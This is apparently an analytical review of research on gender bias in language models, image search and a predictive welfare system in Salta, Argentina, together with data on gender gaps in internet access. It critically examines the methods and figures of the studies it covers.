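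Despite the tiny sample, the American answers closely matched official employment figures, with a correlation of 0.95 across the 12 occupations. For India the correlation was only 0.42 overall, with 0.89 for formal jobs and about zero for informal ones. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to official surveys, which undercount women in informal work. This is plausible, but their respondents were younger, more urban and better educated than average, and may not know much about who does subsistence farming. The study had no comparable employment figures for Kenya or Nigeria.

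A survey like this provides a human baseline only for people who use Facebook, so it can't represent women who are offline. Only 47 people answered in Hausa, about 11 of them women. In the three larger national samples, though, models agreed about equally well with women's and men's answers.

### Direct questions and stories

Kazemi and colleagues then tested eight language models. Five were general models: GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, three versions of Meta's Llama and Mistral Small. The other three were local adaptations: Sarvam-M for India, UlizaLlama3 for Kenya and N-ATLaS for Nigeria.

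The researchers used the same 22 roles in two tests. In the direct test, they asked the model who typically does the job in a given country, and a second AI model scored the answer from −2 to +2. In the media test, they asked for material such as a short video, podcast or film script featuring, for example, "an Indian person" working as a doctor, without mentioning gender. The second model then identified the main character as a woman (+2), a man (−2) or neither (0). When two human readers agreed that a character was a man or a woman, the second model gave the same answer 97 percent of the time.

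When asked directly, the five general models agreed well with local opinion, with an average correlation of 0.81. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models' scores for the roles rose and fell exactly in line with people's. Many roles are associated with the same sex in all four countries, so a model with one worldwide list of men's and women's jobs might also score fairly high. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models reflect each country's own views. A stricter test would check whether a model associates secretaries with men in India, as Indians do.

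When the same five models wrote media, the share of men rose from 44 to 66 percent. For cooks it rose from 16 to 79 percent. To estimate the shift for all eight models, Kazemi and colleagues fitted a regression:

score = β × media + model + role + nationality + error

Here "media" is 1 if the model wrote a story and 0 if it answered a question. The next three terms adjust for some models, roles and nationalities having more female scores than others. β is the average change in score when only the type of request changes.

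They estimated β at −0.72. The scale is four points long, so this is equivalent to an increase of 18 percentage points in the share of men (95% confidence interval about 9 to 28). When they used other programs to score the direct answers, β was between −0.42 and −0.58, a smaller shift but still towards men. GPT-5.1 shifted least of the general models (−0.52), and the oldest Llama model shifted most (−1.09). None of these models was among the strongest by late 2026, so newer ones may shift by a different amount.

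The result for cooks is weaker than it looks. The Yoruba translation confused "cook" with "police officer", but this can't explain most of the shift because Yoruba was used in only one of the eight combinations of country and language. The word is also ambiguous in English. People who think of cooking at home will say cooks are women, while a script about someone working as a cook may be set in a restaurant.

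The stories were less stereotyped than the answers for some roles. Across all eight models, the share of men rose from 11 percent in the answers to 50 percent in the stories for grocery shopping, and from 17 to 63 percent for playing with children. It fell from 86 percent to about two-thirds for legislators, and from 70 to 58 percent for doctors. The skew in the stories is mainly in who gets to be the main character, which is also a representational harm but a different one from showing women mainly doing housework.

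### Why the form of the question matters

Answering a direct question requires a fact about a group, while writing a story requires choosing one particular person. A model that always chose the most likely person would exaggerate existing patterns, making men's jobs more male and women's jobs more female. This can't explain why men replaced women as cooks.

Kazemi and colleagues suspect that the models learned their bias from films and television, where studies find about three male characters for every female one. They also mention Indian and Nigerian cinema. In one study of 232 Nigerian films, only 18 percent of the female characters had paid work. If films are the cause, some of the bias in Hindi and Yoruba may come from local producers rather than the English-language internet. But the team did not examine the models' training data, so this is a guess.

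Developers may also have trained models to answer questions about gender carefully, and a request for a script doesn't resemble such a question. A company that tested its model only with questions could miss bias in what it writes for customers. Kazemi and colleagues cite an earlier study of English by Kristian Lum and colleagues, which found no correlation between short tests of bias and bias in realistic tasks. For the same reason, EuroGEST's probabilities are weak evidence of what a model will write.

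### English, Hindi, Yoruba, Swahili and Hausa

The shift towards men depended heavily on the language of the request.

| Country | Language | Men when asked directly | Men in generated media | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Hindi | 51% | 84% | −1.36 |
| Nigeria | Yoruba | 39% | 72% | −1.27 |
| Kenya | Swahili | 47% | 62% | −0.64 |
| United States | English | 41% | 51% | −0.44 |
| Nigeria | Hausa | 41% | 50% | −0.39 |
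| Kenya | English | 45% | 51% | −0.37 |
| Nigeria | English | 43% | 51% | −0.30 |
| India | English | 47% | 51% | −0.23 |

The shifts in English for India, Kenya and Nigeria were too small to distinguish from zero. Someone who tested these models only in English would find roughly equal numbers of men and women, and could miss that in Hindi five in six main characters were men.

Two details of the design make the exact size of the gap uncertain. The share of men in English media is 51.3 percent for all four countries, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The team may have counted the same pool of English stories four times, in which case the table doesn't show how models portray Indians in English. The direct questions also had English instructions around a short phrase in the local language, while the requests for media were entirely in the local language. Part of the shift in Hindi may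 therefore come from the change in language rather than the change from direct questions to stories. Neither problem affects the comparison between Hindi stories (84 percent men) and English ones (51 percent).

Hindi grammar may have contributed. The published Hindi request uses *vyakti*, a masculine noun meaning "person", with masculine verb forms, which could make a model more likely to choose a male character. But the stories also shifted in Yoruba and Swahili, which don't have masculine and feminine forms.

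In Hausa, the shift was not statistically significant and was almost the same as in English for Nigeria. Kazemi and colleagues take this as evidence that local languages don't always make the skew worse. However, the published Hausa request asks for a story about "some Nigerians" working as doctors, while the other languages ask for one person. Stories that don't focus on one main character score 0, so the plural could have pulled the Hausa average towards the middle. Kazemi and colleagues may be right, but the test needs repeating with a Hausa request about one person.

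UlizaLlama3, the Swahili model, was the only one that leaned towards women when it wrote media content, with a β of +0.26. The other five models tested in Swahili all shifted towards men, so the language can't be the reason. Its developer, Jacaranda Health, had trained UlizaLlama3 further on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers. This is only one model, and the estimate is on the border of statistical significance, but the result fits the idea that a model's output depends on whose words developers collect. It also suggests that a fairly modest amount of text from women can change the output. Adapting a model to a country isn't enough to prevent a shift towards men. Of the other two local models, N-ATLaS shifted towards men about as much as the average, and Sarvam-M shifted less, though the difference could be chance.

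### Why simple instructions didn't remove the skew

Kazemi and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to the request. They told the model either to balance representation across genders, to avoid defaulting to a male protagonist, or to match the real demographics of people who do the job in that country.

The request for balance and the instruction against male defaults made every model except UlizaLlama3 overcorrect, producing more women than the surveyed opinion would suggest. For GPT-5.1, the correlation with local opinion fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the request and to −0.09 with the instruction. A negative correlation means that women tended to appear more often in jobs that local people associate with men. The request for realism avoided the overcorrection but didn't reliably bring any model closer to the survey.

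A model that followed the request for balance perfectly would use equal numbers of men and women in every role, and its output would have no correlation with anyone's opinion. The falling correlation is therefore not a failure in itself, and whether balance is better than matching local opinion depends on what the model is for. The instructions failed because they achieved neither balance nor a match with local opinion. Kazemi and colleagues also didn't test an unrelated instruction, so they can't rule out that any extra sentence would have changed the stories somewhat.

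### An audit with personality data from 48 countries

Surveying people in each country is expensive, so some researchers use existing data. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) uses responses from about 347,000 people in 48 countries to a self-report personality questionnaire. One part measures "emotionality", which includes fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. Women score higher than men on average, but the gap varies between countries.

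They told six models to act as a hiring manager who had already decided to hire "Candidate A". The models knew only the candidate's sex and had to rate the candidate on the questionnaire's 100 statements. Each model did this 400 times for a man and 400 times for a woman, in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese. Choi and colleagues measured the gap with Cohen's d:

d = (women's average − men's average) / average standard deviation

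The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within each group. A d of 1 means the gap between women and men is as large as the typical variation among women or among men.

| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 (US) | 0.41 (South Korea) | 0.47 (Japan) | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
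| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

In Korean, Claude's gap was five times the gap between South Korean women and men. The models' scores ranged from 0.06 to 2.04, a range about two and a half times as wide as the one across all 48 countries. The three American models had larger gaps than the three Asian ones in every language, so the developer seems to matter more than the language. Switching from English to Korean widened Claude's gap but cut GPT-5.2's by about half.

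The comparison with people is less reliable. As Choi and colleagues acknowledge, the people described themselves, while the models guessed about a stranger. Cohen's d also divides the gap between women's and men's scores by the standard deviation, which can be smaller for a model because its scores vary only through slight differences in its answers to the same request. If women scored 0.3 points higher than men in both cases, a standard deviation of 0.6 among people would give a d of 0.5, while one of 0.15 across a model's answers would give a d of 2.0. Some of Claude's high score could reflect consistent answers, so "five times" shouldn't be taken literally.

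A close overall match with the human figure can also hide errors on individual traits. Syn-Pro, a model for the Japanese market, scored 0.54 against a Japanese baseline of 0.47, but it exaggerated the difference between men and women in sentimentality and portrayed men as slightly more anxious than women, the reverse of what Japanese people report. These errors partly cancelled out in the total, as the masculine and feminine words did in the audit of CLIP.

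### Is bias worse in Persian than in English?

In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, Kalhor and Bahrak (2025) tested four models in Persian, which has no gendered pronouns, by asking them for names. In a typical request, they told the model that a friend was studying computer engineering and asked for the friend's name. They used 96 such requests about fields of study, professions, colours and sports, repeated each 100 times, and ran an English version that asked for English names.

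In Persian, the models gave far more men's names than women's for most fields of study. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave no women's names for engineering or business. Kalhor and Bahrak contrast this with a UNESCO figure that about 70 percent of engineering and science graduates in Iran are women. That figure seems high for engineering alone, but even a much lower one would be well above zero.

Their summary says that gender disparities were greater in Persian than in English in every domain. Their own index gives a different answer for three of the four models. It averages the distance from an even split:

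index = average of |2p − 1|

where p is the share of women's names in each category. By this measure, every model except Gemini was more skewed in English.

Both results can be true because the index measures the average gap between men's and women's shares within each job, not women's overall share. If a model gives 20 percent women's names for one job and 40 percent for another, women are underrepresented in both, and the index is (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4. If a second model gives no women's names for the first job and only women's names for the other, half of all its names are women's, but its index is 1. The Persian results were closer to the first case, with fewer women overall, and the English results were closer to the second, with a sharper division between men's and women's subjects. Which language is "more biased" depends on whether the researcher is more concerned with women's underrepresentation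 or with the division between subjects.

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews several multilingual tests and finds no single pattern in how stereotyping varies between languages, which supports the view that languages can't be simply ranked. For *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), Pauli, Barrett and colleagues asked 13 models to write persuasive messages to a man or a woman, such as a request to swap shifts with a colleague. All 13 wrote more warmly to women and more directly to men.

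Pauli and colleagues then had one model, GPT-5-mini, write in 16 languages. The pattern was similar in all of them, and the size of the gap didn't correlate with gender inequality in the countries where people speak each language. This is some evidence that a model's bias doesn't follow local inequality. It isn't conclusive, because the requests were in English and the model may have applied what it learned from English throughout.

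### A close reading of 112 outputs

All of these studies reduce a text to a few numbers, but McKenna and Tshuma (2026) read the texts themselves in *Insidious by Design*. They are academics in South Africa, one white and one Black. They gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot two story openings, each with 12 names that suggest different racial groups and genders. The character gets out of bed in one opening and collects a school-leaving certificate in the other. They also asked each model four questions about development, for a total of 112 outputs.

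The researchers found that the chatbots wrote about men's plans and women's feelings. For example, Schalk, a character with an Afrikaans man's name, has a bursary to study engineering and a timetable for the coming year, while Nompilo, a character with a Black woman's name, is sad and has a text message from a former lover. Fathers were quiet and smelled of engine oil, while mothers cried and embraced people. Characters with Black African names usually came from poor areas and had hardship to overcome. In their answers about development, the chatbots described women as a resource that countries should use better, and none mentioned African feminist scholars.

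A count of main characters by gender would miss nearly all of this, because it would score Nompilo the same as a woman who runs an engineering firm. McKenna and Tshuma could see the difference because they read whole stories and know what a township or a bursary at Stellenbosch University implies. They also considered race, class and gender together, unlike any of the larger tests above.

The study can't show how common the pattern is. It gives no counts for most of its claims, and each chatbot completed each opening once or a few times for each name. Chatbots produce different stories each time, so another attempt might have given Nompilo a bursary. The names also differ in race, gender and often class at once, which makes it hard to attribute a difference between stories to any one of these factors.

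The most striking contrasts may also be unfair, because the stories being compared may have started from different openings. Schalk's celebrations and university plans fit the opening about the certificate, while Nompilo's rooster and morning mood fit the one about getting out of bed. If they did start differently, the openings explain some of the contrast, since a new certificate is a natural reason to make plans. McKenna and Tshuma reasonably call their findings suggestive rather than definitive.

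Their observations could easily be tested on a larger scale. A researcher could generate several hundred stories for each name from the same opening, hide the names, and ask South African readers to record whether the character has a job, a plan or money worries. Adding versions in isiZulu and Afrikaans would show whether the pattern depends on English. The close reading is most valuable for identifying details to count that nobody had thought to include.

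## Image search and welfare software in use

Researchers who audit a language model usually write the prompts themselves, and ordinary users may never type anything like them. Image search is easier to study in ordinary use, because an auditor who types a word in a given country sees roughly what other people there would see. Welfare software, which helps officials decide who needs help, is much harder to study because few people outside the government see its output.

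### Google searches for "person"

*Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) tested whether Google shows more men in countries where women and men are less equal. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis searched Google Images for "person" in each country's main language, using a VPN set to that country, and counted the men and women in the first 100 results. The assistant tried all 153 countries in the 2020 Global Gender Gap Index and got a working connection to 37. Three months later, in November 2021, a second assistant repeated the search in 52 countries.

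In Hungary and Turkey, about 90 percent of the people in the pictures were men, compared with about half in Iceland and Finland and about 30 percent in Belgium. The correlation between the share of men and a country's inequality (one minus its index score) was 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second. The second figure means that inequality accounts statistically for about a quarter of the variation between countries.

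This evidence is stronger than the correlations in the CLIP audit, because it covers 52 countries instead of nine regions and measures something a user can see. Part of the remaining variation is probably noise. Among the countries in both rounds, the August and November results correlated at only 0.60, so a country's score could change considerably in three months.

The correlation doesn't show why the pictures differ. The photographs available in a language, Google's ranking of them and adjustments by the company's engineers could all contribute. Grammar is a less likely cause, because Vlasceanu and Amodio found no significant difference between languages with and without grammatical gender. They also chose the word "person" because even Spanish has a single word for it, whereas a doctor is either *doctor* or *doctora*.

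### Experiments with wig makers and candle makers

Vlasceanu and Amodio then ran three experiments with 395 people in total to test whether such results influence beliefs and hiring. They used four jobs that few people know: chandler (a candle maker), draper (a cloth dealer), peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter).

In the first experiment, 130 people guessed whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job. They then saw a mock page of Google results that showed either nine men for every woman or equal numbers of each, and guessed again. Finally, they looked at photographs of a male and a female applicant and chose one to hire.

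After the balanced pages, 58 percent of the guesses were "a woman", compared with 31 percent after the male-dominated pages. People were about 24 percentage points more likely to hire the woman after a balanced page. However, the male-dominated pages barely changed people's guesses, because most had assumed from the start that men did these jobs. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that balanced results reduce bias than that skewed results create it.

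The second experiment, with 137 people, compared male-dominated pages with pages on which 70 percent of the people were women. This time the male-dominated pages did make the guesses more male, but only by about a third as much as the pages with more women made them more female. The third experiment, with 128 people, included a hiring task, which the second did not. The pages with more women raised the share of women hired by about 33 percentage points compared with the male-dominated pages.

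The participants in the first experiment lived in the United States. The paper doesn't state where the others lived, although they came from the same recruitment website. The nine-to-one ratio was based on searches in Hungary and Turkey, but none of the experiments was designed to test Hungarians or Turks. Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest a cycle in which inequality shapes search results and the results reinforce inequality. They showed a correlation between inequality and search results across countries and, separately, an effect on participants, at least some of whom lived in the United States. The cycle is a reasonable guess about how these findings connect.

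The experiments probably also exaggerate the effect on everyday decisions, because someone who has never heard of a peruker has little except the pictures to go on. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to ordinary use. They asked 423 Americans to run their own Google searches. One group looked for pictures of occupations, another for text about them in Google News, and a control group for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men.

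On a scale from 0 to 1, the associations were 0.06 stronger after picture searches than after either of the others. The average effect is modest, but it was much larger for some jobs. People rated "model" as 0.32 towards women after searching for text and 0.62 after searching for pictures.

### Different search engines, different results

When the University of Amsterdam (2022) announced Vlasceanu and Amodio's study, it said that gender-neutral Google searches produce results dominated by men. This is true of Turkey but not of Finland or Belgium. Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) reported in *Representativeness and face-ism* that it wasn't true of English searches either. In March 2021 they ran automated searches from London, Ohio and California on Google, Bing, the Russian engine Yandex and the Chinese engine Baidu. For "person", Google showed about as many women as men.

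Ulloa and colleagues report the balance between women and men as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If p is the share of women among the faces, they divide the odds of a female face by the odds of a male one:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

The paper's formula squares the ratio of women to men, so Bing's odds ratio of 0.23 means that it showed about two men for every woman, not four as the paper concludes. Converting all eight ratios this way gives the following shares. The 30 percent figure for Google matches the paper's own chart.

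| Search engine | Women among results for "person" | Women among results for "intelligent person" |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% | 30% |
| Bing | 32% | 28% |
| Yandex | 17% | 24% |
| Baidu | 68% | 46% |

Baidu's percentages are based on fewer than 300 pictures per search, and an English query is an odd test of a Chinese search engine. But even among the other search engines, the share of women in results for "person" ranged from 17 to 53 percent. The searches came from the same places and used the same language, so inequality in the user's country can't explain the difference. The companies' choices of pictures and ranking methods must matter too.

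Google's even split disappeared when Ulloa and colleagues added the word "intelligent". They conclude that Google's efforts to reduce bias are superficial. If Google had corrected the simplest searches in only some languages, that could also explain part of the correlation with national inequality. The even results in Iceland and Finland make this less likely, because a company would be unlikely to start with languages that have so few speakers.

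Guilbeault and colleagues collected pictures on a much larger scale, taking the top 100 Google results for each of 3,495 English terms for kinds of people, such as "banker" and "neighbour". They could match 685 of the terms with occupations in US employment statistics. On average, men made up about 54 percent of people in these occupations in the statistics and 57.5 percent in the pictures. Gender associations were also stronger in pictures than in news text, both for terms associated with women and for those associated with men.

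They got similar results when they searched from Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt, Singapore and Toronto. But the search terms came from an English word list and the people who labelled the faces lived in the United States, so these searches can't show what someone in Bangalore would find when searching in Kannada. The searches in all three studies were done in 2020 and 2021, and the results may be different now.

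### Stronger stereotypes in more equal countries

If bias simply mirrored a country's inequality, stereotypes should be weakest in the most equal countries. Several large studies have found the opposite.

In *Gender Stereotypes Can Explain the Gender-Equality Paradox* (2020), Breda, Jouini and colleagues used a survey of 300,000 fifteen-year-olds who took an international maths test in 64 countries. They compared girls and boys of equal ability on two beliefs: that doing well in maths was up to them, and that their parents thought maths was important for their career. On the first belief, boys in the Netherlands scored a third of a standard deviation higher than girls, while girls in Kazakhstan scored slightly higher than boys. The combined gap tended to be larger in countries with a higher Global Gender Gap Index score (a correlation of 0.43).

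Breda and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of the stereotype that maths is not for girls. They have to assume that social norms cause the gap, but it does correlate at 0.64 with a test of how readily people associate men with science.

A similar pattern appears in the text AI models learn from. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) measured how strongly word embeddings in 25 languages associate men with careers and women with family. The association was stronger where GDP was higher (correlation 0.58), though they tested wealth, not the equality index.

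Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, analysed text from more than 70 countries. Gender stereotypes about careers, maths and science were stronger in richer countries and in those that scored higher on a gender equality index. The relationship with the index was weaker than the one with wealth, and it mostly disappeared when Napp adjusted for wealth or individualism, so equality itself may have little to do with how strong the stereotypes are.

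Some of the pattern may come from the method. Napp translated English word lists, including "salary", "corporation" and "wedding", and found a clear career stereotype in American text but almost none in Bengali text from Bangladesh. Bengali writers may stereotype less, or the translated lists may miss their stereotypes. Poorer countries also tend to have less text online, which makes embeddings noisier and could hide a real association.

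Sweden doesn't fit the pattern either. *A World Full of Stereotypes?* reports a career and family bias in Italian embeddings but not in Swedish ones, although Sweden is richer than Italy. Swedish embeddings do associate engineers with men and nurses with women.

These results are easier to reconcile with Vlasceanu and Amodio's than they first appear, because Vlasceanu and Amodio counted how many women appear, while the other studies measured how sharply people or texts divide men's roles from women's. The two measures can give opposite results. In Kalhor and Bahrak's tests, most models gave fewer women's names in Persian than in English but divided the subjects less sharply between the sexes.

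The choice of index also matters. Breda and colleagues point out that the index leaves out whether women and men study different subjects or work in different occupations. Scientific American's *Countries with Less Gender Equity Have More Women in STEM* similarly criticizes research based on the index for missing the cultural attitudes and discrimination that shape women's choices.

Language may still reflect inequality that the index omits. Lewis and Lupyan found that where film subtitles associated men more strongly with careers, women made up a smaller share of science and engineering graduates (a correlation of −0.55). For Wikipedia text, the correlation was only −0.19, too weak to rely on.

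Bias therefore doesn't simply mirror a country's inequality. As a country rises in the index, its search results might show more women while its texts still associate men with maths. These comparisons between countries are also all correlations, so they can't show whether inequality and bias affect each other.

### Predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta

In March 2018 Microsoft and the Ministry of Early Childhood in Salta, a province in northern Argentina, announced a system to predict teenage pregnancy. Three weeks later the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that it could identify by name and address, five or six years in advance, girls who were "86 per cent predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy. The Argentine Congress began hearings that week on whether to legalise abortion, which Urtubey opposed.

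Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio (2023), in *Predictive puericulture in Argentina*, used interviews with officials, news reports and technical reviews to piece together how the system worked. Fieldworkers visited homes, mainly in poor districts of the city of Salta, and recorded their GPS positions. The dataset covered girls and young women aged 10 to 19 and included their age, ethnicity, country of origin, disability status and neighbourhood, and whether they were or had been pregnant. It also included household size, whether the bathroom had hot water and whether the head of household had dropped out of school.

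The ministry did not seek information about boys or men, and the data apparently contained nothing about contraception, sex education, abortion or sexual violence. The data covered 200,000 residents, including 12,000 women and girls in this age group, according to a report in the AI Incident Database that draws on Wired's *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That ‘Predicted’ Teen Pregnancy* (2022). Officials also collected data in rural areas, including one where most residents were Wichí, an indigenous people who have lost land to cattle ranching and soybean farming.

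### Why the accuracy figure was unreliable

An employee of Microsoft Argentina had posted a description of the method online, and journalists connected it with the governor's claim. Researchers at LIAA, an artificial intelligence laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, studied the description. Their paper *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019) identified three serious problems with the method.

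The first was a mistake in the test. Developers should test a model on records that weren't used to train it. Because relatively few of the girls had been pregnant, the developer used SMOTE, a method that adds slightly altered copies of records from the smaller group. But the developer added the copies before splitting the records into a training set and a test set, so near-copies of the same girl's record could end up in both.

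For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 girls have been pregnant. To match the other 900, the developer makes nine versions of each of the 100 records, then sets aside a random fifth of all the records for testing. Each version in the test set has eight near-copies elsewhere, and the chance that none of them is in the training set is about 0.2⁸, or one in 400,000. A model could therefore score very well by memorising the girls in its training data. LIAA points out that even a model given only the girls' names could do this.

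The second problem was bias in the data. Many families hide a teenage pregnancy or end it secretly, and some groups are probably better able to do so than others. A model trained on the pregnancies that fieldworkers heard about could therefore overestimate the risk for groups less able to keep a pregnancy secret.

Finally, the data were unsuitable for predicting a pregnancy five or six years ahead. The developer needed information from five or six years before a pregnancy, but the survey recorded a girl's circumstances at the time of the interview, together with any current or past pregnancy. At best, the system could guess whether a girl was or had already been pregnant.

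LIAA concludes that nobody can know the system's true accuracy. Even if the 86 percent figure were correct, it would not have meant what Governor Urtubey said. Eticas Foundation's *Microsoft partners with Argentinian Province to predict teenage pregnancies and school drop-outs* gives a false positive rate of 15 percent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 girls will become pregnant. The system would flag 86 of them, along with 135 of the other 900. Only 39 percent of the flagged girls, 86 of 221, would become pregnant. Urtubey had spoken of almost 500 girls whom officials needed to go and find.

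### The feminist critique and what happened next

Feminist activists responded with an open letter, asking in its title whether the system was artificial intelligence or a patriarchal trick. They argued that the system couldn't deal with the social and economic causes of teenage pregnancy. Paz Peña and Joana Varon went further, arguing that it gave opponents of abortion an excuse, since laws allowing abortion would seem unnecessary if officials could predict and prevent pregnancies among poor girls.

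Hagerty and colleagues place the system in a longer history. In the early twentieth century, Argentine doctors and officials promoted *puericultura*, a form of eugenics that monitored mothers to improve the population. CONIN, a child nutrition charity, was one of the organisations involved in the Salta system. Its founder, Abel Albino, opposed abortion, contraception and sex education in schools, and described Argentina as "dangerously empty".

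The evidence about motives is circumstantial. Hagerty and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far Albino was personally involved, and they describe similarities and continuities with *puericultura* rather than a simple causal link. The ministry may well have mainly wanted to help pregnant girls.

The criticism of the data is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The model had information about a girl's ethnicity and bathroom but none about the man or boy involved, so it could associate pregnancy only with her and her household. The data also left out the province's policies. Until 2018, Salta did not provide the comprehensive sex education that national law had required since 2007. In 2018, a ten-year-old girl whose stepfather had raped her faced obstacles to a legal abortion there.

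Researchers could have started by asking the girls, as the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) did in *El pediatra me dijo que estaba embarazada* (2026), a study of unintended early pregnancy in Salta. The study argues that statistics can't capture what girls experience or how they understand a motherhood that most of them did not choose or could not prevent.

Both foreign and local organisations were involved in the Salta programme, as Grewal and Kaplan's theory would predict. Microsoft supplied the basic technology, a server outside Argentina held the data, and UNICEF and a housing charity founded in Chile took part. The provincial government, under its governor, ran and promoted the programme. Blaming only Microsoft or only local conservatism would therefore overlook others who were involved.

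The World Wide Web Foundation urged the ministry to publish a technical report, document the system's effects and explain how the model related to the causes of teenage pregnancy. The ministry did none of these. According to Eticas Foundation, four other Argentine provinces and La Guajira in Colombia were negotiating to adopt Salta's systems. Argentina legalised abortion in 2020. Al-Sibai reported in *Final Predestination* that it was still unclear what the authorities had done with the data.

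The allocative harm is hard to establish because the ministry published no record of which girls received help because of a prediction, whereas an auditor in the loan example could count how many women were approved. A system with these flaws would probably have sent help to the wrong girls and missed others who needed it, but nobody has shown how often this happened. The loss of privacy is better documented. One journalist watched an official open the file of a pregnant sixteen-year-old, apparently at random, which included details of her medical treatments, schooling and drinking water.

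## Surveys of who is online and who uses AI

Unequal access to the internet is the first link in the proposed chain from inequality to bias, and the one with the best evidence. Most of the figures come from two organisations. They survey different people and express the gap differently, so their headline numbers can seem to disagree.

### How the two main counts work

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, collects national surveys of who has used the internet in the past three months, on any device, and estimates missing figures. ITU (2026) estimates that 79 percent of the world's men and 74 percent of women are online. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.94, and ITU treats 0.98 to 1.02 as parity. A year earlier, ITU's *Data show a lack of progress in closing the gender gap* (2025) reported a ratio of 0.92, the same as in 2019.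 The gap has therefore narrowed slightly after years without change, though ITU also revises its old estimates every year.

GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, covers only low- and middle-income countries and only the internet on phones. For GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026), interviewers questioned more than 16,000 people face to face in 14 countries. GSMA's *Methodology* (2025), written for the previous edition, defines a user as someone who has gone online on a mobile phone at least once in the last three months, even on somebody else's phone. An owner has sole or main use of a phone or SIM card. The gap is a share of the men's figure:

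gender gap = (men's share − women's share) / men's share

The gap is one minus ITU's ratio, so ITU's ratio of 0.94 is a gap of 6 percent. GSMA's gap is larger, at 12 percent, partly because GSMA leaves out rich countries, where women and men are usually about equally likely to be online.

Both definitions require very little use, so a woman who borrows her husband's phone once to send a WhatsApp message counts the same as a man who is online all day. The surveys also miss some of the people most likely to be offline. In 2024, GSMA's interviewers could not enter parts of Ethiopia where 27 percent of the population live because of conflict, and they skipped some remote areas in other countries.

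For countries without a survey, GSMA predicts the gap with a machine learning model whose inputs include national income, schooling and the UN's Gender Inequality Index. Any correlation between these predictions and gender inequality will partly reflect those inputs, so a researcher comparing access with bias in AI should use only the surveyed countries.

### South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa

In low- and middle-income countries, 810 million women don't use mobile internet, compared with 595 million men, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026). More than two-thirds of these women live in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The men's share in the table was calculated by working backwards through GSMA's formula.

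| Region | Women online by phone, 2017 | Women online by phone, 2025 | Gender gap, 2025 | Men online by phone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 23% | 35% | 26% | 47% |
| South Asia | 17% | 51% | 25% | 68% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 40% | 56% | 15% | 66% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 57% | 77% | 1% | 78% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 61% | 79% | 3% | 81% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 61% | 87% | 4% | 91% |

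The gender gap in mobile internet use is now almost the same in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, but it fell much further in South Asia. The share of South Asian women online tripled in eight years, and the gap fell from 66 percent to 25. In sub-Saharan Africa the gap fell from 36 percent to 26, but the number of women who don't use mobile internet rose from 211 million to 226 million because the population grew quickly.

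Owning a suitable phone is a separate problem. In sub-Saharan Africa, 34 percent of women have a smartphone and the gender gap is 22 percent, according to *Smartphone gap keeps African women offline* (Malinga, 2026).

The choice of region affects the measured gap, as it did in the audit of CLIP. ITU's 2025 score for Asia and the Pacific was 0.91, which seems fairly close to parity, but that region includes China and Japan as well as India and Pakistan. GSMA's figures for South Asia alone are much worse.

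### Between countries and within them

The gap between rich and poor countries is far larger than the gap between women and men. In high-income countries 93 percent of people are online, and in low-income countries 32 percent, a difference of 61 percentage points. Worldwide, men and women differ by five. (The figure of 20 percent for women in low-income countries, which UN Women quoted in 2024, now looks too low. If the ratio of women to men in those countries resembles the 0.78 that ITU gave for Africa, about 28 percent of women there are online.)

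In GSMA's figures, 77 percent of women in Latin America use mobile internet, compared with 47 percent of men and 35 percent of women in sub-Saharan Africa. Raising women's use in sub-Saharan Africa to the men's level would therefore close only 12 of the 42 points between the two regions' women. The other 30 points reflect a regional gap that affects men almost as much as women.

Parity can also exist where access is poor. ITU found as many women as men online in small island developing states in 2025, although less than two-thirds of the people there used the internet. The Global Gender Gap Index can likewise show parity where outcomes are poor for both women and men.

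The gender gap also varies within countries. GSMA finds that it tends to be two to three times wider in rural areas than in urban ones. A campaign for cheaper smartphones might be enough to get a woman in Lagos online but do little for one in a village in northern Nigeria.

### The cost of phones and data

Most people who are offline could get a signal, since 97 percent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network. Price is a bigger obstacle. According to ITU, the median cost of a basic monthly mobile data plan is 1.2 percent of income per head worldwide but 6.1 percent in the least developed countries, three times the 2 percent target that many governments and agencies use.

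Income per head is an average over everyone in the country, not a wage. The country's poverty makes data expensive for everybody, but a woman with half the average income would need 12.2 percent of it for the same plan, twice the share that someone with the average income would need.

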